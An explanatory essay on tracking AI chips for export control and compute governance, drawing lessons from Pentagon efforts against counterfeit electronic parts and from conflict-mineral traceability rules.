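# What counterfeit defence parts and conflict minerals teach about tracking AI chips

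## What it means to track a product, and why AI chips are to be tracked

Tracking a product means recording where it came from, who has held it and where it has gone. Food companies do it to recall bad batches. Governments use it to keep certain goods away from certain people, and two of their attempts are more than a decade old. In one, the US Defense Department and its suppliers try to keep counterfeit electronic parts out of weapons. In the other, US law requires companies to report on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, because armed groups there have made money from the mines. Since about 2023, researchers and lawmakers have proposed tracking AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run advanced AI.

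The proposals start from an optimistic premise. In a 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, pointed to existing registers of cars, shares and nuclear material and argued that tracking physical goods is technically easy when only a few companies make them. That may well be right about the technology, but counterfeit parts and conflict minerals are less encouraging precedents, because in both trades people can make money by separating an item from its record.

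### A numbered bag

At a tin mine, for example, an official closes a bag of ore with a plastic tag numbered 4417 and writes that number in a ledger, with the weight, the date and the name of the mine. The miner sells the bag to a trader in town, who sells it to an exporter, who ships it to a smelter abroad. At each sale, the buyer and seller sign a new entry under 4417.

The bag's *provenance* is where it came from and who has held it. *Traceability* is the ability to work this out from records, or to use the records to follow the bag onward to whoever has it now. The signed lines, in order, are its *chain of custody*. Custody differs from ownership, since the driver who takes the bag to the port has custody of it without owning it. The *Global Traceability Standard* from GS1 (2017), the organisation behind the barcode, so defines a chain of custody and a chain of ownership separately. The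 distinction matters more for AI chips than for ore, because one company can own a server that sits in a second company's building and does work for a third.

Industries define traceability differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) compared several definitions in *The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (2025) and found four common elements: the product's origin, its geographical path, its chain of custody and its physical evolution, meaning how processing has changed it. They add that whoever traces the product must be able to establish these facts with some confidence, usually from documents.

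The ledger records tag number 4417 and is connected to the ore only through that tag. This link between a physical item and its record is the *binding*. If a trader moves the tag to a different bag, the ledger becomes wrong even though every line is still in order. Better bookkeeping does not prevent this. A blockchain, which is a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards, preserves false entries as well as true ones, and the IEA and OECD warn that it does not assure the quality of the data people enter. The material itself can also serve as the tag, for instance through the mix of isotopes peculiar to one ore deposit, but smelting changes the material, so this kind of fingerprint often fails partway down the chain.

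Now suppose that a militia holds a mine across the valley, and that nobody may lawfully sell its ore. Diggers carry the ore to the permitted mine at night, the official tags it, and it leaves with that mine's papers. This is *laundering*, which means giving a forbidden item the papers, tags or labels of a permitted one. *Diversion* instead takes lawful goods out of the lawful trade. For example, an exporter who has permission to sell only to certain smelters might ship a bag of lawful, genuinely tagged ore to a smelter that the rules exclude. A perfect inspection at the mine would stop every laundered bag but no diverted ones, because nothing is wrong with a diverted bag until the exporter ships it to the wrong smelter.

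In GS1's scheme, a number can identify a type of product, a batch or one individual item. Bag 4417 has its own number, but the grains of ore inside it do not, and the smelter melts the contents of many bags together. Companies then often fall back on *mass balance*, checking that the quantity of approved material going out matches the quantity that came in. Chips are easier to track than ore because they are never melted together, so each one can keep its number for life. But a chip goes into a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a crate, and somebody has to record what went into what at every level.

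### Whether it is genuine, where it came from, where it is now

A tracking system can show whether an item is genuine, where it came from, and where it is now. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be useless for the others.

With counterfeit parts, the concern is whether the item is genuine. For example, a dealer may offer an aircraft component that its original supplier stopped making years ago, and it could be an old part from a scrapheap with a new label. An unbroken chain of custody back to the factory is good evidence that the part is genuine. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (2026), by Pease, Wallace and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists counterfeits among the risks that buyers face when they cannot trace products to their origins. But the buyer can also get some evidence from the part itself, by X-raying it, opening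 it or running a current through it.

Conflict minerals raise the question of origin, which is much harder to answer by examining the product. Tin from a militia's mine is perfectly good tin, so the buyer needs to know its history. The IEA and OECD point out that even with a complete history, a company may know which mine a mineral came from but nothing about the conditions there. They treat traceability as one aid to *due diligence*, the wider set of steps by which a company finds and reduces risks among its suppliers or customers.

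Tracking an AI chip means knowing where it is now and who has it. The regulator seldom has reason to doubt that the chip is genuine, and the factory that made it is known. A chip's location and holder are harder to track than the mine an ore came from, because they can change. A chip that was in a permitted data centre on Monday can be on a lorry on Tuesday, so somebody has to keep checking for as long as the chip is worth stealing or reselling.

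*Backward tracing* follows an item back to its source to establish whether it is genuine and where it came from. *Forward tracing* follows an item from its maker to its current holder to establish where it is now. GS1 calls the first "tracing" and the second "tracking", though in everyday use people treat the two words as interchangeable.

The direction of tracing affects who has a reason to cooperate. In backward tracing, the buyer can press suppliers for documents by withholding payment or future orders. In forward tracing, the seller has already been paid and must get information from a customer who may need nothing more from it. GS1 notes that tracking systems in ordinary commerce tend to leave out final customers, who may have no duty to keep records and whom the other parties often cannot identify. Leaving them out is sensible for a product like canned soup, but the final user of an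 AI chip is the one the regulator cares about.

Direction also determines where the supply chain is narrowest. Ore comes from many small diggers, passes through a few smelters and spreads out into millions of products, so the OECD advises manufacturers to concentrate on the smelters. The chip supply chain is narrowest at the start. When the Asterisk essay appeared, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make advanced AI chips. Recording every chip when it is made therefore looks manageable, but tracking it gets harder with each resale.

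The two directions partly overlap. Tags on ore travel forward with the bag, and an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country will use its serial number to work backward to the last lawful buyer. Still, a system built to reassure buyers about a product's past does not automatically give sellers information about its present.

### What an AI chip is, and why AI needs so many

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) restricts the term to high-end chips for data centres, which excludes the processors in phones, cars and games consoles. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers began using them to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. Google designs its own AI chips,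 called TPUs.

Training a model means passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. The biggest models do not fit on a few chips, so developers connect thousands with fast cables and split the work among them. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. The Asterisk essay roughly estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 10,000 laptops running for a month. Those laptops would cost $24 million to buy, while the original training run cost perhaps $4 million to $12 million on AI chips. The estimate also leaves out the difficulty of getting the laptops to exchange data quickly enough. Once a model is trained, its owner needs more chips to run many copies of it for customers.

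The research group Epoch AI measures the result in "H100 equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that was the industry's workhorse in 2023. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) it put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at about 100,000 units. By late May 2026 the largest one in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Prometheus, had reached about 760,000. (The number of physical chips is smaller where the chips are newer and faster.)

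These quantities affect how accurate tracking needs to be. One bad component can disable a missile, whereas one stray AI chip matters little to anyone but its owner, though a few thousand in the same building might matter a great deal. A tracking system for chips could therefore tolerate some losses, provided the missing chips do not all end up in one place.

### Two reasons to track them

The more immediate reason is export control. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions. An export licence applies at the moment of sale. After that, anyone can resell the chip, which is small and valuable, and a lawful buyer in a permitted country can pass it to a forbidden one, as smugglers do. The main proposed remedies are a *chip registry*,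 which records each chip's identity, owner and transfers, and *location verification*, which is central to the Chip Security Act.

The longer-term reason is *compute governance*, which means using control or knowledge of computing hardware to govern how AI develops. Sastry and colleagues set out the case. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. A large cluster of them is hard to hide, officials can count chips and their capacity, and sellers can refuse to supply a customer. A government that knew who had large numbers of chips could therefore see who was able to train a powerful model, steer chips toward some uses, and enforce rules against others. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among their examples of how to do this, though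 they disagree widely about which of the examples, if any, would be desirable.

Later rules could build on such a registry. The Asterisk essay describes a possible rule under which developers would register large training runs in advance, as builders apply for permits. An international agreement to limit some kinds of AI development would need something similar, because each country would want evidence that the others had no hidden data centres.

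To enforce export controls, officials mainly need to notice when a controlled chip leaves permitted hands. To support an international agreement, they would need a nearly full count, including chips sold before the registry began and chips from makers outside it. A system could therefore be quite good for enforcing export controls but far from adequate for supporting an agreement. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used. A chip can be where its owner promised and still be used to train a model that breaks the rules, just as a fully traceable bag of ore can come from a mine that employs children.

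### Four questions for any tracking system

Ore, missile parts and AI chips have little in common physically. The systems for tracking them are easier to compare, because each has to answer the same four questions:

1. What binds the item to its record?
2. Who keeps the record, and who checks it?
3. What happens when somebody finds a fault?
4. What does the system cost, and who pays?

Some bindings are harder to break than others. A thief can move a plastic tag in seconds. Removing a printed serial number takes tools, and copying a secret cryptographic key from inside a chip should take a laboratory.

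The keeper of the record might be a government agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog, or there might be no single keeper. Pease and colleagues describe a design in which each company keeps its own records and cryptographic links join them into one timeline, so no central database is needed and companies disclose only what they must. The OECD observes in *Understanding responsible business conduct and traceability* (2026) that a company can trace its products thoroughly for its own purposes without sharing the information with its customers or the public. Whoever checks the records may work for the company being checked.

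The response to a failed check gets less attention than it should. *Critical Minerals Traceability for Energy and Economic Security* (Gagnon, Hegarty and Raboca, 2026) names four criteria for an effective system: technical infrastructure, standardised data, collaboration along the supply chain, and governance and verification. It gives the response to a failed check no heading of its own. A mismatch in a ledger changes nothing until someone stops a shipment, opens an investigation or refuses the next sale. That person also has to sort out the innocent cases, such as a torn tag or a broken chip that was scrapped without anyone updating the register.

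The cost of tracking minerals falls mostly on the people at the start of the supply chain, who are often the poorest. The IEA and OECD warn that heavy requirements can push small miners into informal markets, where nobody records anything. By contrast, the AI chips most common in 2023 sold for $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to the Asterisk essay, so even an elaborate tag would add little to the price. Chip owners may lose more from reduced secrecy than from the expense. A register of who holds how many chips, and where, would be very useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of strategic and commercial information among the risks of compute governance.

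## Counterfeit parts in American weapons, and attempts to detect them

The US military keeps its weapons far longer than chip makers keep producing the chips inside them. A manufacturer may make a part for 18 months, while the weapon that needs it may serve for 18 years or longer, according to Senator Carl Levin's statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). Military orders are often too small to keep a production line open. When a repair depot needs to replace a chip in a 20-year-old radar, the manufacturer and its authorised distributors (dealers under contract to sell its products) may have none left.

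The depot then has to buy on the open market, from independent distributors and brokers. These dealers have no contract with the manufacturer and can buy from anyone, including each other. Some run their own test laboratories. Others, as Senator John McCain put it at the hearing, are just conduits "with a phone and a desk". GAO's *Defense Supplier Base* (2010) gives the B-52 bomber as an example of a weapon that has outlasted expectations and now needs parts from such sellers. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

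### How scrap becomes a new military chip

In the defence industry, "counterfeit" covers used parts altered to look new as well as copies made from scratch. The used parts are a large share of the trade and come from electronic waste, much of it from the United States. Workers in southern China pull chips off old circuit boards, wash them, sand away the original markings, coat the tops to hide the sanding and print new markings. Toohey (2011), then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip makers, told senators that counterfeiters used open fires and acid baths as well as digital printing and laser marking.

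Thomas Sharpe, a vice president at the parts distributor SMT, toured the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Shantou in July 2008. He told the senators that he saw chips drying on a riverbank and bins of brand-name components ready for processing. His interpreter said that 30 to 40 per cent of the parts that brokers sold in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit, and that local buyers knowingly bought them at a 70 per cent discount, accepting that up to 15 per cent might not work. These figures come from one interpreter, not a survey, but they make commercial sense, because a maker of cheap gadgets saves money by buying chips at 30 per cent of the normal price even if 15 per cent of them fail. People in Shantou told Sharpe that they saw the work as recycling, but it becomes fraud when someone sells the chips abroad as new.

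The typical fake is a real chip with false printing on top. That printing links the chip to its specifications by giving the part number, the date of manufacture and often the grade. Military-grade chips have to work at temperatures that would stop an ordinary chip, and they cost more. McCain read out a Business Week report in which a trader near Shantou admitted that employees sanded commercial chips and relabelled them as military. The trader added that the dates were entirely fake, because the chips came from boards of the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted parts made after 2000.

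### Three investigations

In 2009 GAO set out to learn how much the Defense Department knew about counterfeits in its supply chain. Its auditors looked at 16 weapon programmes and visited supply centres and contractors. They found that the department had no way of counting counterfeits. Two databases recorded defective parts, but people filing reports chose the cause from a list that had no code for "counterfeit". An Air Force official who searched more than 94,000 entries found three that discussed counterfeits. The auditors then searched five years of records for 11 terms. Fewer than 1 per cent of the reports contained any of the terms, and only a few of those had anything to do with counterfeits. Offices also defined "counterfeit" differently. One supply centre counted only false trademarks, while another also counted false claims about quality.

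Interviews were more productive. Navigation oscillators used on over 4,000 Air Force and Navy systems had been failing at a high rate, and after the contractor removed the counterfeits from the parts bins, it could not account for five of them. One supplier had packed a rubber washer from a hardware shop as a brass one for a submarine, and had labelled an ordinary PC circuit as a missile-guidance part worth $7,000. In another case, Army officials recognised the serial number on a helicopter bolt as that of a defective bolt that had been cut in half for destruction. An X-ray showed where the halves had been welded back together. The serial number was genuine, and it exposed the fraud only because the officials knew that the bolt with that number was supposed to be scrap.

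GAO's next investigation went to the sellers. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators invented a company, with fictitious employees and a website, and applied to join three internet platforms where vendors offer military-grade parts. Two platforms admitted it, one of them without all the documents it had asked for. Nobody called the references. Between August 2011 and February 2012 the investigators bought 16 parts, in three categories:

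- Seven orders were for real part numbers that were rare or out of production.
- Five were for real part numbers with an impossible date, later than the manufacturer's last production.
- Four were for invented part numbers, which staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee had made by changing the portion of a real number that sets out the part's performance.

None of the 16 parts was legitimate. The investigators sent the 12 from the first two categories to SMT's laboratory, which judged all of them "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term an independent laboratory uses. They did not test the last four, because no genuine version existed to compare them with.

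The impossible dates are the most direct evidence that vendors supplied whatever marking the customer ordered. The manufacturer of one memory chip last shipped it in 2003, but the two that arrived were dated 2006 and 2007. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply invented part numbers. GAO notes that a vendor may have ignored the wrong characters and sent the nearest real part, but a dealer who checked stock before quoting a price would have found nothing to sell. Six of the 40 also bid on the real part numbers, where an ordinary buyer would have had no reason to suspect them.

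GAO warns against generalising from this sample, which does not show that every part on the open market is fake. The investigators deliberately asked for rare parts and bought from the first of the lowest bidders to supply enough information to complete a purchase. Of the 396 vendors who responded, 334 were in China and 25 in the United States, and this way of choosing sent all 16 orders to China. The exercise does show that a careless buyer looking for an obsolete part could receive nothing but fakes.

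The Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating counterfeit electronic parts in March 2011. It asked several large contractors and testing companies what suspected counterfeits they had found over two years, and they reported 1,800 cases covering about a million parts. Staff traced about 100 of these cases back from buyer to seller. More than 70 per cent led to China, and nearly all the rest to known resale points in Britain and Canada. The committee published its findings as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) reports that a single Shenzhen supplier was the source of about 84,000 suspect parts.

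One of the traced parts was a transistor in the night-vision and targeting system of a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. It had passed through these hands:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold it to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold it to E-Warehouse, in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold it in April 2008 to Thomson Broadcast, in Massachusetts.
4. Thomson sent it as "e-scrap", among 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), a recycler that also distributes parts.
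5. TCG sold it as new in July 2010 to Texas Spectrum Electronics, because it had arrived in what looked like its original packaging.
6. Texas Spectrum sold filters containing the transistors to Raytheon.
7. Raytheon delivered the filters to the Navy inside three targeting systems, one of which went to a ship in the Pacific fleet.

A part that one company had thrown away re-entered the market as new stock two steps from a major defence contractor. TCG later offered more of the same lot to two other customers, and both refused. One of them had hired a laboratory, which identified the parts as suspect and notified TCG, but TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem from the Senate committee. Each company could name its own supplier when the committee asked, so in a sense the parts were always traceable, but it took a Senate investigation to put the answers together.

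None of this evidence shows how many counterfeits are in American weapons. The Senate's 1,800 cases include only those that had been detected. A survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010), which also enforces the export controls on AI chips, covered 387 companies and organisations and found that incidents had more than doubled between 2005 and 2008. (Levin gave the figures as 3,868 and 9,356, and GAO as about 3,300 and over 8,000.) Respondents attributed part of the increase to better detection and record-keeping, so the number of fakes may have grown more slowly than the number of reports. In a letter of May 2026, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, was still asking the Pentagon which weapon systems had the highest percentage of potentially counterfeit parts.

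### Checking the papers and the part

A buyer on the open market can check a seller's documents and examine the part. Checking documents is cheaper. A complete set, with an invoice for every sale back to the manufacturer, shows who is supposed to have held the part and gives the buyer somebody to ask. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys spare parts for all the armed services. On its *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance Program* page, it tells sellers of microcircuits to supply either such documents or a test report, and to wait for written permission before they ship.

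But a seller willing to re-mark a chip can also forge a certificate. In one case that GAO collected, a supplier of substandard titanium for fighter aircraft had repeatedly issued certificates for tests that the metal had not passed. Even an honest document may describe less work than the buyer assumes. BAE Systems, which makes the ice-detection system for the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft built by Boeing, hired a California company called Tandex to find about 300 chips and screen them for counterfeits. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the other 250 or so without inspecting them. The fraud came to light after a chip fell out of its socket and someone found it loose inside an ice-detection module.

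Next, an inspector examines the chip under a microscope for sanding scratches, a top surface whose colour differs from the bottom, and bent leads (the metal legs that connect a chip to its board). The inspector may also wipe the chip with solvent, which may dissolve a counterfeiter's coating but should not remove a manufacturer's marking. Air Force technicians kept four fake microprocessors out of F-15 flight computers by noticing odd spacing between the printed characters.

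SMT's laboratory went much further with the undercover purchases. Each "part" was really a batch of several samples, and the laboratory put the batches through up to nine tests. Added up across the 12 batches, GAO's results look like this:

| Test | What it can reveal | Batches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched surfaces, poor printing | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscope | Fine traces of sanding or grinding | 10 of 12 |
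| Opening the package | A wrong or inconsistent piece of silicon | 9 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the leads | 6 of 12 |
| Ordinary solvents | Coatings or markings that come off | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger solvent | Coatings that resist the ordinary solvents | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray imaging | Differences in internal size or wiring | 3 of 12 |
| Measuring the package | Dimensions outside the industry specification | 1 of 12 |
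| Soldering test | Leads that do not take solder properly | 1 of 12 |

The simplest test did best, which is encouraging, but the inspectors were specialists and the parts came from some of the cheapest sellers on the market. GAO's 2010 review found that the staff who assemble and repair military equipment had no training in recognising counterfeits. GAO also describes no genuine parts mixed in with the suspect ones, so the table does not show how often a genuine chip would fail the tests.

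Counterfeiters also adapt to new tests. SMT told the senators that in August 2009 it had reported a new coating that looked like the manufacturer's own surface and survived the acetone test. By June 2011 it had seen a way to remove markings without applying a new coating. Raytheon's head of supply chain operations said that inspectors sometimes had to work at the scale of microns, and that counterfeiters found a way round each new test soon after his company developed it.

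X-ray imaging shows the inside of a chip's package without damaging it, including the size of the *die* (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits), the frame that holds it and the wires that connect it. It works well when the die is the wrong size or when supposedly identical chips differ inside. It is of little use against a salvaged chip of the right type, because the inside looks exactly as it should. X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals present. Military specifications required the chips' pins to contain at least 3 per cent lead, and half of GAO's batches failed this test, including several with no lead.

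To read the markings on the die, a laboratory has to open the package with acid or a cutting tool. In one batch, the markings showed that the silicon came from a competitor of the claimed manufacturer and had a different part number. This test is the closest thing to proof, but it usually ruins the chip, so the buyer opens a few and trusts the rest. This is a problem when parts are scarce. The F-15 programme once needed two spares when only two existed anywhere in the supply chain, so nobody could run the destructive test the programme would have preferred.

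GAO gives no prices for these tests, but its descriptions suggest that electron microscopy costs more than inspection or X-rays. The laboratory usually inspects and X-rays every sample but puts only two under the electron microscope. Defence officials told GAO in 2010 that testing something like a 50-cent fastener could take too much money and time. Missing a fake can cost much more than testing. When suspect memory chips turned up in the mission computers of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, the repair cost the government nearly $2.7 million.

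### Why a fake can pass a test for genuine parts

The most obvious test seems to be switching the chip on. An electrical test shows that the chip works now, under the test conditions, and some engineers thought this was enough. A Boeing engineer told the Senate committee that many used parts were as reliable as new ones. The chief engineer on a cargo aircraft programme at L-3, another contractor, said the company's system tests would show whether a part worked.

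A functioning chip can still be a bad one. Manufacturers design their tests to catch factory defects, such as a dead circuit or a lead that will not take solder. They don't need to check whether a chip is 15 years old, because it has just been made. A salvaged chip probably passed the same tests when it was new. In GAO's results, 11 of the 12 suspect batches passed the soldering test, which laboratories normally use to make sure that legitimate components will behave in production.

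The test does not detect damage done after a chip was made. Xilinx, whose chips had been counterfeited for the P-8A, told the committee that workers may have overheated the chips when removing them from old boards. Some damage of this kind stays hidden for an unpredictable time, so a chip may work at first and fail in service. General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, made the same point and added that a used part may be near the end of its life. A relabelled commercial chip may work at room temperature but fail at the hotter or colder temperatures that the buyer paid extra for it to withstand, so the tester has to heat and chill it.

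L-3's experience supports the manufacturers. In November 2010, the company noticed that the failure rate of one memory chip in its cockpit displays had risen from 8.5 to 27 per cent. Further tests found "multiple abnormalities", including a recoated surface. Electrical failures did eventually reveal the fakes, but only as a pattern across many chips, about three-quarters of which had not failed. By then, L-3 had installed parts from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays.

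L-3 had also relied on a sample, 18 chips that the Chinese supplier chose and sent for testing. They were authentic, so L-3 bought another 10,000 without testing those. Even an honest random sample of 18 would have been weak evidence. If a fraction *p* of a large lot is fake, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains no fakes is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sample of 18 would contain no fakes about 15 per cent of the time if a tenth of the lot were fake, and about 83 per cent of the time if a hundredth were. This calculation doesn't apply when the seller picks the sample, because the seller can send 18 good chips whatever the rest are like. Counterfeiters do the same with parts that come in reels, splicing genuine parts into the beginning, middle and end of a reel of fakes, where companies tend to take samples.

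### Marking chips with plant DNA

All these tests must be repeated each time a chip changes hands, so the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) wanted a mark that would stay with a genuine part. In August 2012, its *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962* (2012) announced that suppliers would have to mark microcircuits (federal supply class 5962) with DNA. The requirement took effect on 15 November. One company, Applied DNA Sciences of New York, supplied the marks, which it made from plant DNA, and gave each supplier a different one. Suppliers could mix the DNA into the ink of the visible part number or add an invisible mark. To check a chip, an inspector would swab it and have the DNA analysed.

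The DNA seems to have worked well as a tag. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) describes trials in which an American chip maker marked about 14,000 parts and a factory overseas marked more than 350,000. An independent laboratory tried and failed to defeat the mark by chemical and mechanical means. In a trial run, analysts correctly authenticated every swab they received.

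The chip industry objected to the marking requirement. *Pentagon stirs up semiconductor industry with its requirement to mark parts* (Keller, 2012) quotes SIA's letter to DLA: "A counterfeiter need only mimic the material of the marker". SIA also argued that manufacturers would have to alter long-established processes in billion-dollar factories, and it asked DLA to postpone the requirement. JEDEC, which sets standards for microelectronics, asked who would be liable, what would happen with older chips, and whether the marks met military rules on matters such as storage temperature and fungus. A DLA official replied that the agency had not postponed anything. DLA had asked the industry in October for other marking methods (Defense Logistics Agency, 2012), and SIA offered alternatives in a second letter, *Public Comments* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2012).

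DLA's trials are better evidence of whether the mark can be copied than SIA's assertion, at least for the methods that the laboratory tried. The cost is harder to judge. DLA did not expect it to be significant and thought suppliers would pass it on in their prices. But DLA also decided to reimburse suppliers for the annual licence, because some could not afford to comply in time. The licence covered the mark, ink, detectors, training and authentication.

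A bigger weakness was that DLA accepted the mark from any "trusted source", a group that included manufacturers and authorised distributors, but also independent distributors and testing companies that had passed DLA's vetting. The testing companies did not need documents tracing the part to its manufacturer. The DNA identified the business that had sold the chip to DLA. If a testing company bought 500 chips from a broker, overlooked 20 fakes and marked the whole lot, every swab would match. The analysis would correctly show that this company had marked the chips, but the company would have accidentally laundered the 20 fakes, in the sense used for ore, by giving them a tag that no counterfeiter could have forged.

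The mark was still useful because an investigator could use it to work out whom to ask. A chip is separated from its paperwork once somebody takes it out of the packet and puts it in a depot's parts bin, but the DNA would still be on it years later. DLA's trials showed that the mark was hard to remove or copy, but they did not show that the chip was genuine when it was marked.

Keller reported in November 2012 that the requirement was leading many manufacturers and authorised distributors to decline to bid, which threatened to leave DLA with the brokers, the riskiest sellers. A critic of the policy later claimed in Electronics360's *Point Counterpoint Two Views on DNA Marking* that DLA bought 90 per cent of its semiconductors from authorised sources before the mandate, and more than 90 per cent from unauthorised ones afterwards. Those figures come from an opponent in a debate, and such a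 complete reversal invites some doubt, but DLA's next step suggests that there was a real problem.

On 15 December 2014, DLA stopped asking suppliers for marked chips, and its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, took over the marking. The agency wanted a simpler process, a lower overall cost and "maximum participation" by suppliers, according to Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components*. DLA also stopped reimbursing licences. Under the new arrangement, described in the Defense Logistics Agency's *DNA Marking* (2016), the laboratory receives each chip after DLA has awarded the contract, marks it and sends it on for distribution.

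This solved the problem of reluctant suppliers, but the mark now shows only that a chip passed through DLA's laboratory. An investigator can use it to look up the contract and the supplier, and a depot can tell a chip that DLA issued from one that somebody slipped in later. The mark gives no evidence of what happened to the chip before it reached Columbus, and by then it may have passed through several brokers. The 2016 notice is for at least four marks a year, which suggests that each mark covers many chips, more like a batch number than a serial number.

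### Giving a chip its identity in the factory

A chip's manufacturer is better placed than anyone else to vouch for it, because it made the chip. If the manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to copy and records its type, grade and date of manufacture, a buyer can check the chip against that record no matter how many brokers have owned it. Sanding off the markings and printing new ones doesn't change the chip's identity, so the record would still show that a chip with a military label was a commercial one, or that it was made in 1994.

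DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called SHIELD in 2014 to develop a version of this. It aimed to make a *dielet*, a speck of silicon about a tenth of a millimetre across and costing less than a cent, which a manufacturer would place inside the chip's package. The dielet would hold a secret cryptographic key. An inspector would hold a probe close to the chip to power the dielet by radio. A server would then send a challenge, and the dielet would return an encrypted answer that only the right key could produce. A counterfeiter who copied the chip's printing or recorded an earlier answer would still not have the key.

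DARPA also wanted sensors in the dielet that would register signs of tampering, such as exposure to light. The sensors matter because a chip salvaged from a scrapped computer still has a valid key, so the key alone does not reveal that the chip is used. The dielet would also have no electrical connection to the main chip, so it would authenticate only itself, not the main chip. The buyer would have to rely on the dielet being too fragile for anyone to move to another package.

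A factory identity is also only as useful as the record behind it. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* quotes a manager at the test-equipment company Teradyne, whose previous employer investigated faulty chips returned by customers and found that the chips were its own. They had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain, and somebody had picked them up and sold them. Every one would have passed an identity check. Stopping them would have required a record that the company had rejected them, just as the Army needed to know that its helicopter bolt was scrap.

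Chip makers have been slow to adopt such identities even though much of the technology exists. Many track their own chips through part of manufacturing to improve quality, but they seldom share data with the companies before and after them in the supply chain. The firms that package and test chips work on thin margins and have been reluctant to adopt even a basic standard for recording which piece of silicon went into which package. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this is changing because important customers have begun to insist, including governments and the operators of large data centres, who want to trace chips that silently produce wrong answers. The Teradyne manager recalled that the previous employer refused to give customers an identifier they could read until it became a condition of the sale.

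None of this helps with the chips the military most needs to check, which are old ones. Nobody can now give a factory identity to a microprocessor that left the factory in 1995 and has since been in a broker's drawer or on someone else's circuit board.

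## Defence rules on trusted suppliers and reporting

Section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012 became law on 31 December 2011, less than two months after the Senate Armed Services Committee's November hearing on counterfeit parts. It ordered the Defense Department (DoD) to rewrite its purchasing rules so that contractors would buy electronic parts from safer sources, report suspected fakes and pay for the ones they let through. It also required a single department-wide definition of "counterfeit" that included used parts sold as new. The act set a maximum of 20 years in prison for knowingly trafficking in counterfeit military goods whose failure could do serious harm, twice the maximum for a first offence of ordinary counterfeiting.

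DoD applies Section 818 mainly through two contract clauses in the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Clause 252.246-7008 controls where contractors buy electronic parts. Clause 252.246-7007 requires larger contractors to run a system for detecting counterfeits and to report them to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a web database where agencies and companies warn each other about bad parts. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) replaced the surrounding chapter from 1 February 2026, as part of a drive to remove unnecessary rules, but kept the counterfeit provisions, including both clauses.

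### Where a contractor may buy

Under *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), the current version of clause 7008, a contractor has to try sources in this order:

1. If the part is still in production or in stock, the contractor buys it from the original manufacturer, from a supplier that the manufacturer has authorised, or from a dealer that gets such parts only from them.
2. If none of those has the part, the contractor may use an independent supplier that it has approved itself, following industry standards for inspection and testing. The contractor then takes responsibility for the part's authenticity.
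3. If approved suppliers don't have it either, the contractor may buy elsewhere, but must promptly tell the government's contracting officer in writing and must inspect, test and authenticate the part.

The duty to notify and test also applies when a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or when the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and has not been mixed with used or returned stock. The transistors that TCG received as scrap and resold as new would be an example, but the provision helps only if the buyer has doubts, and the packaging had convinced TCG.

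Section 818 originally called the acceptable independent suppliers "trusted suppliers". Wifcon's *Amendments Related to Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts* shows that Congress later removed that wording. The clause now uses "contractor-approved suppliers", which makes it clearer that the contractor approves them. The government can audit a contractor's choices. DoD says it will generally do this during wider reviews of the contractor's purchasing, and the contractor may keep buying unless DoD objects. DLA's own lists of vetted suppliers had 39 distributors and 20 testing companies, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016).

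A contractor that is neither the manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must also be able to track parts from the original manufacturer to the moment the government accepts them, including parts already inside an assembly. The tracking can be "risk-based", so the contractor may put more effort into parts whose failure would be dangerous. If the contractor cannot trace a part, it must inspect, test and authenticate it. In either case, the contractor must keep the paperwork and show it to the government on request.

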